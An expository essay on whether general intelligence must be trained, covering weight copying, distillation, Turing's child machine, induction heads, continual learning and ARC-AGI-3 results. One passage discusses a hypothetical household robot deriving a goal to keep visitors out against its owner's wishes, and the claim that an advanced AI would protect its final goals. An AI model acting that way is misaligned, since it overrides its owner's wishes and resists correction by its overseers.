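A neural network on a computer is much easier to copy than a brain because its weights are already stored as numbers in a file, while the strengths of a brain's connections would have to be inferred from photographs. The 32 billion weights of Olmo 3's larger model take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. An ordinary gigabit connection can transfer an exact copy in about nine minutes. The copied weights work only in a network with the same arrangement of layers, but the file that describes that arrangement is small.

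Fine-tuning starts from a copy and trains it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Most of the fine-tuned model's knowledge still comes from the original. Because Olmo 3's developers published its intermediate versions, another laboratory could start where pretraining ended and do only the nine days of post-training itself. If every day of the original project cost the same, those nine days would cost about $440,000, or 16% of the total.

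Distillation trains a new network, the "student", on the outputs of an existing one, the "teacher". The student is often smaller, so that it costs less to run. Instead of learning only from the token that really came next in a text, the student can learn from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible token:

L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, sᵢ is the student's, and Σ sums over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". An ordinary training example supplies only the answer, "Canberra". A teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana", so the student also learns which mistakes are reasonable. Developers who cannot see the probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

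Distillation doesn't copy a mind, however good the teacher. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned. A true emulation would either remember the event or report that it had no such memory. Unlike a diary, the teacher in distillation can answer new questions, and developers can ask as many as their resources allow. But the student still learns only from the answers it receives. On its first run, before distillation, its weights are normally as random as those of any other new network, so it still has to be trained.

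### Whether someone must learn first

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang calls education and loaded memory "interchangeable". Once one system has been properly educated, engineers can copy its memory into another and skip the education time. He adds that loading a long list of beliefs is not a substitute, because a learner organises its memory in ways that no list of statements expresses. By that standard, the loaded memory has to come from a system that learned, so typing rules into Cyc was not equivalent to educating it.

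If he is right, the claim that every human-level system must be trained is false. A copy of a human-level model, or an emulated surgeon, would be human-level although nobody had trained it. A defender of the claim could answer that a copy is the same mind running in a second place, so it has been trained. That keeps the claim true as worded, but the second machine still takes only nine minutes to become competent.

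One can still make the weaker claim that someone or something must have learned first, but this may be true only by definition. A competent machine contains a great deal of information about the world, and that information came from somewhere. If "learning" covers every possible source, including evolution and the programmers' own schooling, then the claim cannot be false and is useless for forecasting.

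A narrower version of the claim is that a machine can have a skill only if some person or system has already acquired that same skill through experience or training. Chess is a counterexample. The people who wrote traditional chess programs knew the rules and something about good play, but their programs went on to beat everyone, playing at a level nobody had learned to reach. The programs found good moves by calculating what followed from the rules, which are complete and fit on a page.

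Facts are different, because nobody can calculate the capital of Australia or the safe dose of an anaesthetic from the rules of logic. Someone has to observe the world or read the work of someone who did. A random-number generator could produce Olmo 3's weights by luck, but the odds against that exact file are about 2 to the power of 500 billion to one. So the weaker claim is a real constraint on knowledge, but it constrains skills only where nobody can write down rules from which a computer could work them out. Most human jobs need a lot of knowledge, and few have rules as complete as those of chess.

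### One education for many machines

A country that wants a thousand more surgeons has to educate a thousand people. Developers of neural networks pay for pretraining once per lineage, meaning a trained model and everything copied or fine-tuned from it. Olmo 3's $2.75 million cost works out to $2,750 each over a thousand copies, or $2.75 each over a million. Each copy still needs chips and electricity to run.

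A forecaster should therefore add the full training time only once, to the date of the first human-level machine in a lineage. After that, the number of machines depends on the supply of hardware. A forecaster who allowed time to train each machine separately would expect human-level AI to spread over decades, and could be badly wrong. Developers who change the arrangement of the layers usually have to pretrain again, though, because the old weights generally no longer fit. Copies also inherit whatever the original learned badly.

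Billions of adults have already learned enough to be human-level, so the need for prior learning won't delay the first emulation of a human brain. Its date depends on scanning and on filling the gaps in our knowledge of biology, which may well take longer than training a network. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on LessWrong, concludes that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If the first human-level machine is a trained network instead, there will be no human-level predecessor of its kind to copy, so its developers will have to provide all the training that it and its predecessors need.

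## The case that general intelligence must be taught or trained

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated how long programmers would need to write a machine that could pass for an adult, and suggested teaching a machine instead because he wanted a faster method.

### Turing's estimate

Turing's target was a machine that could play the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Human-level AGI is a much harder target, so his estimate is, if anything, too low for it.

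Turing thought the program would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent, because he believed the brain uses most of its capacity to retain visual impressions. By his figures, 10⁹ digits is half the content of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he worked with held about 165,000 binary digits, about 1/6,000 of what he thought necessary, but he expected engineers to close that gap. Writing the program was the harder problem. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and he reckoned that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

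Turing's arithmetic holds if the digits he wrote were also binary. At a thousand digits a day, 10⁹ digits take a million working days, so sixty people would each have to work 333 days a year to finish in fifty years.

Three thousand person-years is a lot of labor but not impossible, since Cyc used about two-thirds as much. Turing's doubtful assumptions were that the programmers would know what to write, would never have to correct it, and would need only 10⁹ digits. The weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up about 500 times as many digits, and at Turing's pace sixty people would need some 25,000 years to type them in. A hand-written program might be far more compact than trained weights, but nobody has produced one with the same abilities.

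### The child machine

Turing saw three components in an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He proposed that programmers write only the state at birth. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that a program like it would therefore be easy to write. Educating the program would then take about as much work as educating a human child.

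Turing did not expect the first design to succeed. An experimenter would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change to fix it.

Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward. A teacher can convey little this way, Turing noted, because each signal amounts to one yes-or-no answer, and identifying one letter of the alphabet takes four or five such answers. A child who had to discover the text of "Casabianca", a poem that schoolchildren used to recite, by guessing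 and being hit for every wrong guess would be hit many times. The teacher therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

Turing also considered a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. Most of its memory would hold definitions and propositions, each marked with its status, such as proven theorem, conjecture or statement by an authority. Suppose the teacher tells the machine to do its homework. The machine records as a fact that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored fact that everything the teacher says is true, and derives the order to do its homework. It is built to carry out any order that it classes as well established, so it starts work. Muggleton treats this design as a separate route to AI and sees its continuation in his own field, inductive logic programming, where programs infer new logical rules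 from examples and background knowledge. Even Turing's most elaborate child machine, then, still needed a teacher to supply facts.

Proudfoot, in *Child machines*, describes Turing's own trials with a "P-type" machine, which started with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so he worked through the machine's steps on paper. It learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he called the result disappointing. According to Proudfoot, he persisted because he thought education would "in practice be an essential" for anyone who wanted a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. His claim is about what is practical and leaves open whether such a machine could, in principle, exist without education.

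### Four arguments for training

Turing's estimate is an early version of the argument that nobody can write down what an adult knows. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang go further in *Safe Baby AGI*, saying that hand-coding the knowledge even for childlike intelligence "borders on the impossible". One reason is that people cannot state much of what they know, such as how they recognise a friend's face. Another is that the rules they can state don't cover every situation. Turing's example was a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones, and then meets a faulty signal showing both. He agreed that no set of rules could cover every such case. This is a strong argument against typing in an adult's knowledge, but it doesn't apply to a program that works out its answers from complete rules, as chess programs do.

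Bieger and colleagues also argue that a machine is general only if it can handle environments its designers did not foresee. That is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the machine must be able to learn. A machine could start with an adult's competence and keep learning, as an adult does after moving to a new country. They add that the first AGI will have no experience at switch-on. This follows only if its makers cannot load knowledge from elsewhere, and loading trained weights is now routine.

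In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes a broader argument from a pattern he sees across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Later the program stops improving, and a more general method overtakes it by using more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that searched for edges and simple solid shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of a mind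 are endlessly complex, and that programmers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

Sutton's argument only partly supports the case for training, because he recommends search as well as learning. He notes that learning played little part in the 1997 chess program. But search requires predicting the result of each action, and outside games with complete rules, either someone has to describe the world in detail or the machine has to learn about it. The successful methods Sutton cites also kept some structure that people had designed. For example, modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in an image.

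Every system that now comes close to broad competence got there through training, and no hand-written system has come close. This is the best evidence for training, but it is less varied than the number of models suggests, because nearly all of them are networks of one general type, pretrained on text. It also gives less support to the education Turing had in mind, in which a teacher brings up a machine much as parents bring up a child.

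### Raising a machine like a child

In developmental AI, a machine starts with a few innate abilities and acquires the rest by acting in a real or simulated world, with people's help. In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett distinguish the intelligence a system has realised at a given moment from its potential intelligence, the most it could reach in its lifetime. Good upbringing helps a system realise more of its potential, and sooner.

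*Raising AI* lists nine ways to help a learner. A tutor can give extra rewards for progress, split a task into parts, begin with easy versions, pick out instructive situations, take over the learner's movements, demonstrate, call out instructions, explain, or share the work. Bieger and colleagues tried seven of these on a very simple learner, which kept a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. It had to find its way across a 15-by-15 grid, solve a sliding puzzle with six squares, or do both in turn. In the cases they show, each of the seven methods reduced the number of steps the learner needed to reach perfect performance, but they stress that these cases are illustrations and that a learner sometimes does better without a tutor. Tutoring can also teach the wrong thing. For example, a chess pupil who earns points for captures may put off a guaranteed win to take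 more pieces. Human tutors are also slow compared with a simulated learner, which can take thousands of steps per second, so a lesson that saves steps may still take longer.

In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) designed a setting for such lessons, loosely based on a preschool for human children, and described how to set one up in an online virtual world. Early systems would learn there and take tests suited to their stage, and "graduates" would move on to something like ordinary schooling. This framework for teaching and testing still required a system capable of learning from it.

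Other researchers built robots, following Turing's suggestion that a machine should have "the best sense organs that money can buy". Proudfoot describes Cog, a 1990s robot with a head, torso, arms and hands, which many people helped to train by getting it to reach for things and play with toys. A later robot toddler, Diego-san, learned to reach for objects and move them to its mouth. It also smiled with the timing of a four-month-old, who gets his mother to smile as much as possible while smiling as little as possible himself. The researchers found this pattern in real infants and programmed it in, so Diego-san did not have to learn it. Proudfoot concludes that developmental robotics is still a long way from a machine with an infant's social intelligence.

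In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2023) think the developmental approach has more potential than language models or hand-built systems, because a machine that learned from its own experience and from people would acquire common sense and learn whom to trust. They acknowledge that no developmental project has fully reached the level of a two-year-old who does not yet speak fluently. No system built this way has learned to read skilfully and sceptically, and the approach has not scaled to adult competence.

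Turing's remark about rewards suggests one reason pretraining got so much further. If a reward is a yes-or-no answer, the identity of the next token, out of a vocabulary of 100,000, gives an untrained network as much information as about 17 rewards. Each token gives less information later, when the network can guess most of them, but the network still gets a new correction at every token without a teacher present. People had also already done the slowest part by writing the text, whereas a robot has to gather its experience in real time.

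### An ability to learn that nobody designed

Pretraining made language models competent, as intended, and also gave them much of their ability to learn from their input. This weakened the argument, made by defenders of design, that training only produces fixed skills and that somebody would still have to design the ability to learn.

In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a user pairs "sea" with "la mer", "oysters" with "huitre" and "the window" with "la fenetre", then writes "cheese" and leaves a gap. A good model fills in "fromage", although the user never mentions French or translation. The model can already translate these words, so the examples mainly serve to identify the task. The model can also pick up patterns it has never encountered.

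Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a mechanism that does this. Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One kind, the induction head, works together with another head in an earlier layer. The opening of the first Harry Potter book keeps mentioning a family called the Dursleys, and the model reads their name as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". It can learn to complete the name as follows:

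1. When the name first appears, the earlier head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The record on "leys" shows that it came after "urs".
2. Later in the passage, the model reaches "urs" again. The induction head looks back for a token that came after "urs" and finds "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" forward, which raises the probability that the model gives to "leys" as the next token.

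The same rule gives the wrong prediction when "Mrs Potter" first appears. "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the model predicts "D". The rule works for any tokens, and Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with random sequences that no model could have memorised.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, at which point the models gave the later token roughly 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, formed in the same period. They normally rely on a head in an earlier layer,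 which one-layer models lack, and those models made the jump only after the team changed their design so that a single head could also use the previous token. In small models made up only of attention heads, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team did not remove heads from its full-size models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

The training data matter as much as the network. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with number labels, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could do well just by memorising the labels. The test used two new characters,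 randomly labelled 0 and 1, so the network could find the answer only in the eight examples in the sequence.

Transformers became able to learn from examples when the training data resembled language in two ways. The same items had to appear in bursts, as a person's name does in a news story, and many items had to be rare. As the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, the networks got better at learning from the examples and worse at remembering the labels from training. They did both well when a few characters were common and most were rare, to about the same degree as words in many languages. Recurrent networks, an older type, failed on the same data with the same number of weights. Earlier researchers had designed training specifically to teach networks to learn from examples, but language models gained the ability without their developers aiming for it, because ordinary text has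 these properties.

More recent work can predict when induction heads will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted this formula:

N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of training tokens the model has processed when the heads appear, B is the number of passages it processes before each change to its weights, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each, the heads should appear after about 400 million tokens. The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. The heads did not form when Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text in which pairs of tokens rarely repeated.

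*Agentic Large Language Models* instead describes in-context learning as emerging only at around 100 billion weights. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions of in-context learning. A two-layer model can repeat a pattern, but filling in "fromage" also requires knowing French.

Induction heads do not explain everything called in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes them from "function vector" heads, which, according to Aoyama and colleagues' summary of its results, carry out tasks like the French example. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in small open models, disabling the non-attention part of the strongest induction head's layer can do as much damage as disabling the head itself. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with prompts in which copying a nearby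 example gave one answer and following the rule gave another. About a third of the models favoured the copied answer, a few favoured neither, and the rest followed the rule. Yang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning consists of several abilities that can develop separately.

Whatever the exact mechanism, training gives a network that starts with random weights the ability to learn things its developers never put in. This partly meets the demand for machines that can handle unforeseen environments, although the model loses what it learns this way once the input is gone.

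### Success does not prove necessity

A defender of design can accept all of this and still deny that training is necessary. Developers have spent far more on training than anyone has spent on the alternatives. Cyc's whole budget would pay for perhaps one leading language model, so the comparison may reflect funding more than what is possible. This objection has some merit, but in the fields Sutton describes, researchers usually tried building in human knowledge first, before most of the money went to training, and general methods overtook it later.

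General intelligence might also require training without requiring human data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model trained without any human data. It learned in context to look up items, reverse strings and work out simple mathematical relations, such as which of several numbers is largest. Training on two kinds of fixed artificial data gave much weaker or narrower results. So the ability to learn from context can come from training without human text, although such a model would still lack facts about subjects such as France or medicine.

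The best reason to doubt that training is strictly necessary is that people can study what training produces and then build it themselves. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, examined a simplified transformer and found that the weights of an induction head have a fairly simple structure. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent directions, and in their experiments three of these accounted for the head's appearance. An engineer who knew that structure could presumably set the weights by hand, so that the network had an induction head the first time it ran.

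To write a large model this way, researchers would have to understand the rest of it equally well, and they are nowhere near that. They also found induction heads by examining networks that had already been trained. So Turing's practical claim holds up better than the absolute one. Training may not be the only possible route, but it is the only one that has produced broad competence in a reasonable time. The hand-set induction head also shows that the mechanisms of learning are the easiest part of a mind to write. On its first run it could continue a pattern in text in any language, without any information about what the words meant. A designer who could write the other mechanisms of learning too would have a system that was able to learn well at switch-on but still had to learn nearly everything.

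## The case for building a learner and letting it acquire the rest

Some researchers would call a machine generally intelligent at switch-on if it could learn well, even before training had given it any competence. They want programmers to design the ability to learn and leave knowledge, skills and perhaps even goals to experience. Turing hoped that the program for a child machine would be easy to write, but most of the researchers in this section think it is the hard part and that nobody has written it yet.

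### Wang's fixed core

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which is how people live all the time. An emergency room doctor has to start treatment before all the test results are back, without time to consider every possible disease. She uses what she knows and changes her mind if the patient gets worse.

Wang calls his own system NARS. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he lists five stages in its life:

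1. Intrinsic core. Programmers write the reasoning program and the structure of its memory. The core contains nothing about any particular subject and never changes.
2. Executable operations. These are the system's senses, limbs and software tools, which determine how it can interact with the world. They differ from one copy to another.
3. Initial memory. The memory can start empty or with content that programmers load. The system can revise loaded content later.
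4. Education. A tutor, human or machine, controls what the system experiences, or programmers feed it chosen materials.
5. Exploration. Once the system is mature enough, its makers release it to learn without supervision. In practice this stage can overlap with education.

Wang holds that the system's intelligence comes from the core and its capability from everything else, and that neither can replace the other. A well-designed system might never do anything useful if its education is confusing, and education usually can't repair a defect in the core. NARS is as intelligent on its first day as it will ever be, which is almost the opposite of a seed AI that gains most by rewriting its own design.

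Language models don't fit this division neatly. Their training code is a kind of fixed core, but much of their ability to learn from a prompt developed during pretraining, when induction heads formed. Wang could call this ability one more acquired capability, but then experience can turn a poor learner into a much better one, and the distinction between intelligence and capability matters less than he suggests.

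### Whether education also sets the goals

Wang relies on education to make a machine friendly because he considers the core morally neutral. In his 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, he compared asking for a "safe" design to asking parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. The trouble would come from goals the system derives for itself. Suppose a household robot starts with the goal of keeping the floor clean and learns that visitors bring in mud. It may derive the goal of keeping visitors out, and pursue it even when its owner would rather have company than a clean floor.

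Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would protect its final goals, a point he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He added that such goals would make the AI's behavior partly predictable. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, we could confidently predict that it would finish in time, even if we couldn't predict its moves.

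Bostrom and Wang were partly describing different machines. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that keeps its final goals separate from its other goals and judges every plan by the final ones. Wang's system has no protected set of final goals, and a derived goal can come to conflict with the goal it came from. We can't tell from either argument which kind of machine people will build first.

Humans offer some evidence against Wang's stronger claim. In his 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that evolution gave people social desires, such as wanting others to think well of them. He knew of no convincing explanation of how it did so, since people have no sensor for a good reputation as they do for the smell of food. If he is right that these desires are innate, built-in goals can survive decades of learning, though this is little help to a designer who doesn't know how to build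 them in.

Wang also pointed out that even a machine with fixed, excellent goals can do harm in an unfamiliar situation because it doesn't know enough. He did not claim that education would guarantee safety, since nobody can fully control what a learner experiences.

### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with random connections.

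Not everyone accepts this account of the cortex, so Byrnes also makes the argument for the brain as a whole. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

The argument makes it likely that a compact design for a general learner exists, but we can't infer from it how long people will take to find one, because a short answer can be very hard to discover. Byrnes notes that there are dozens of contradictory theories of what the six layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toys. Critics ask why nobody has found the algorithm already, given the billions of dollars companies spend on AI. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they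 first became possible, but cites wheeled suitcases as an exception. He adds that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof may still turn out to be elegant.

For Byrnes, AGI means an AI that can work out for itself whatever it doesn't yet know. He compares three views of how AI might come to do industrial design:

- Many economists expect people to do research and development to adapt AI to the job.
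- Many AI researchers expect other AIs to do that research eventually.
- Byrnes expects that nobody will have to do it. There are eight billion copies of roughly one human brain design, and a copy that wants to do industrial design can learn how.

He makes the same point about robots. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves within a few hours, without needing an engineer to modify their brain first.

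Byrnes believes that language models will never reach this level, though he doesn't argue for that in the essay and admits he could be wrong. As an example of what they can't do, he gives founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Hardly any individual person could do this either, but groups of people do, and Byrnes counts groups of AIs as well.

### Sutskever's student

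Sutskever thinks the term "AGI" has led people to expect the wrong kind of machine, a finished system that can already do every job. He told Patel that the term caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else. Pretraining then strengthened the expectation, because more of it made a model better at almost everything. By that standard, Sutskever said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.

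He would rather build "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go" and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Like a new employee, it would learn each job through a period of trial and error. Patel added that copies of the model could learn different jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. The combined model might then be able to do every job in the economy, so a machine that at first met only the learning definition of AGI would come to meet the competence definition too.

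A 15-year-old can already speak, read, do arithmetic and find her way around a city, though, so a machine like her would need a good deal of training before release. Byrnes expects the machine to start from random connections, and Wang allows for an empty memory. All three separate learning ability from competence, but they disagree about how much the machine should learn before release.

The same point applies to Sutskever's evidence that people learn more efficiently than machines. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he said that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, far less practice than an AI needs. But the teenager has also spent fifteen years watching traffic and learning how objects move. Sutskever suspects that emotions also help by giving people a sense of whether things are going well long before the final result.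 He declined to explain how he would build a better learner. Two days after the article appeared, he clarified that existing methods would keep improving AI but "something important" would still be missing.

### Learning that never stops

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning for as long as they run. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that people once did not need the phrase "continual learning" because everybody assumed that learning continues. In his view, researchers need the phrase only because they build models whose weights never change in use.

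Sutton and Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. An agent's picture of the world can therefore only be a rough approximation, suited to the part the agent is in, and it has to change when the agent moves or the world changes. Javed gave the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

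More training before release would not solve this, they argue, because somebody has to foresee what the agent will need. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, like a bat, you would have to find experts who could generate suitable data. One interviewer objected that companies have successfully trained self-driving cars largely in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever real roads turned out to be different, and that he wants the agent to do this work itself.

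The obvious way to build such an agent is to keep training a language model after its release, one conversation at a time. This causes catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the network learned before, because the same weights store many different things.

A made-up example with two weights shows how. A tiny network predicts a café bill by adding one weight for a coffee and one for a cake. It has learned that a coffee costs $1, so its coffee weight is 1. Its training has not included any cakes, so its cake weight is 0. A customer then buys one of each and pays $3. The network predicted $1, so its weights must rise by a total of 2. If both weights change at the same rate, each rises by 1. The network now predicts the right total, but with a coffee at $2 and a cake at $1. It has forgotten the price of coffee, which is still $1.

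Sutton's remedy is to give every weight its own step size:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − ηᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

This is the ordinary training rule, except that the step size, η, has a subscript i because it differs from weight to weight. If the café network has a step size of 0.01 for coffee and 0.99 for cake, and its loss is half the squared error, the same bill moves the coffee weight to 1.02 and the cake weight to 1.98. The total is right, and the old coffee price has barely changed. In a large network, most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only a few of them.

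The hard part is choosing the step sizes. If the café really did double the price of coffee, a network with a tiny step size for coffee would take a long time to learn the new price. So while it learns everything else, the network also has to learn which weights should change quickly. Javed therefore doubts that anyone could convert an existing language model, and expects to train a new one from scratch with the new method.

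The second part of the remedy is continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating how each weight affects the loss. Continual backpropagation adds a way to keep a network able to learn new things, a problem related to preserving old knowledge, though the addition doesn't directly protect that knowledge. Sutton explains that a new network's random weights give it a great variety of units, some of which happen to be useful starting points. Training gradually uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding a few new units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they help. Sutton says that he and his colleagues published the algorithm in *Nature*.

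Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, but this is a forecast, and the company he founded depends on it being true. Javed said that other researchers had explored similar ideas in more limited settings, but that nobody had shown them working in general on a single stream of experience. Oak Lab hopes to do that within a couple of years.

For now, some developers avoid the problem by updating a model on large batches of data from many users. Javed believes that Cursor, a coding tool, improves its autocomplete model this way. This method works for what users have in common, but one person cannot teach her own copy something that only she needs.

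Neither man thinks a learner has to start with nothing. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects people to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning.

### How to measure a learner

An exam measures what a system has already learned, so a researcher who builds a learner needs a different test of how good it is. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills suggests one. His measure of efficiency accounts for prior knowledge, experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything the system has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent by his definition.

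Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose tests follow this definition. In the first test, from 2019, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models that answered immediately did badly on it for years, and models that reasoned first did much better. But the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that developers had also, deliberately or not, trained their models on many similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the correct colours, although the prompt never mentioned colours.

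The third test, ARC-AGI-3, uses games instead of fixed puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written while the games were still in development, expected them to allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn. A game works like this:

1. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nobody explains the rules or the goal.
2. On each turn the player takes one action, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. The game then shows what changed, and waits for as long as the player wants to think.
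3. The player has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.
4. Each new level is harder and usually combines rules from earlier ones.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys or flowers. They assumed only what they call core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide, and that some objects pursue goals. Except for easy opening levels, they also rejected any level that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private.

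The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from raising the average too much. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an AI that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would get 40%.

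The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. Many games had more than two finishers, but the 100% figure doesn't mean that an average person would finish them all. The human baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed it.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the set of private games used for commercial models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

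ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. With this harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

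Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites critics who attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. That criticism fits some other results better. Zeng and colleagues got about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and test it. But they reported the score themselves, and the public games are easier and open for anyone to study. The Provider Adapter mostly gives Astra a better memory, and neither of its features gives hints about how to play. Even without it, Astra's score was about 125 times the best score in March.

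The cost is a better reason for caution. Astra learns from fewer actions than people do, but it uses a lot of computation on each one, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count. The Standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game if it covered all 55 games in the set. The foundation paid human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether Astra is the learner they wanted

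These results suggest that ordinary training has already produced a general learner. Nobody told Astra the rules of the private games, but at least with the better harness, it worked them out in fewer actions than a typical successful player. It kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the next steps of its plan, in a shorthand it had made up. This is close to what Chollet asked for, and it counts against the idea that a machine needs a completely different algorithm to figure out an unfamiliar situation for itself. Developers might have trained Astra on similar games, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier tests, but the private games were designed to differ from the public ones.

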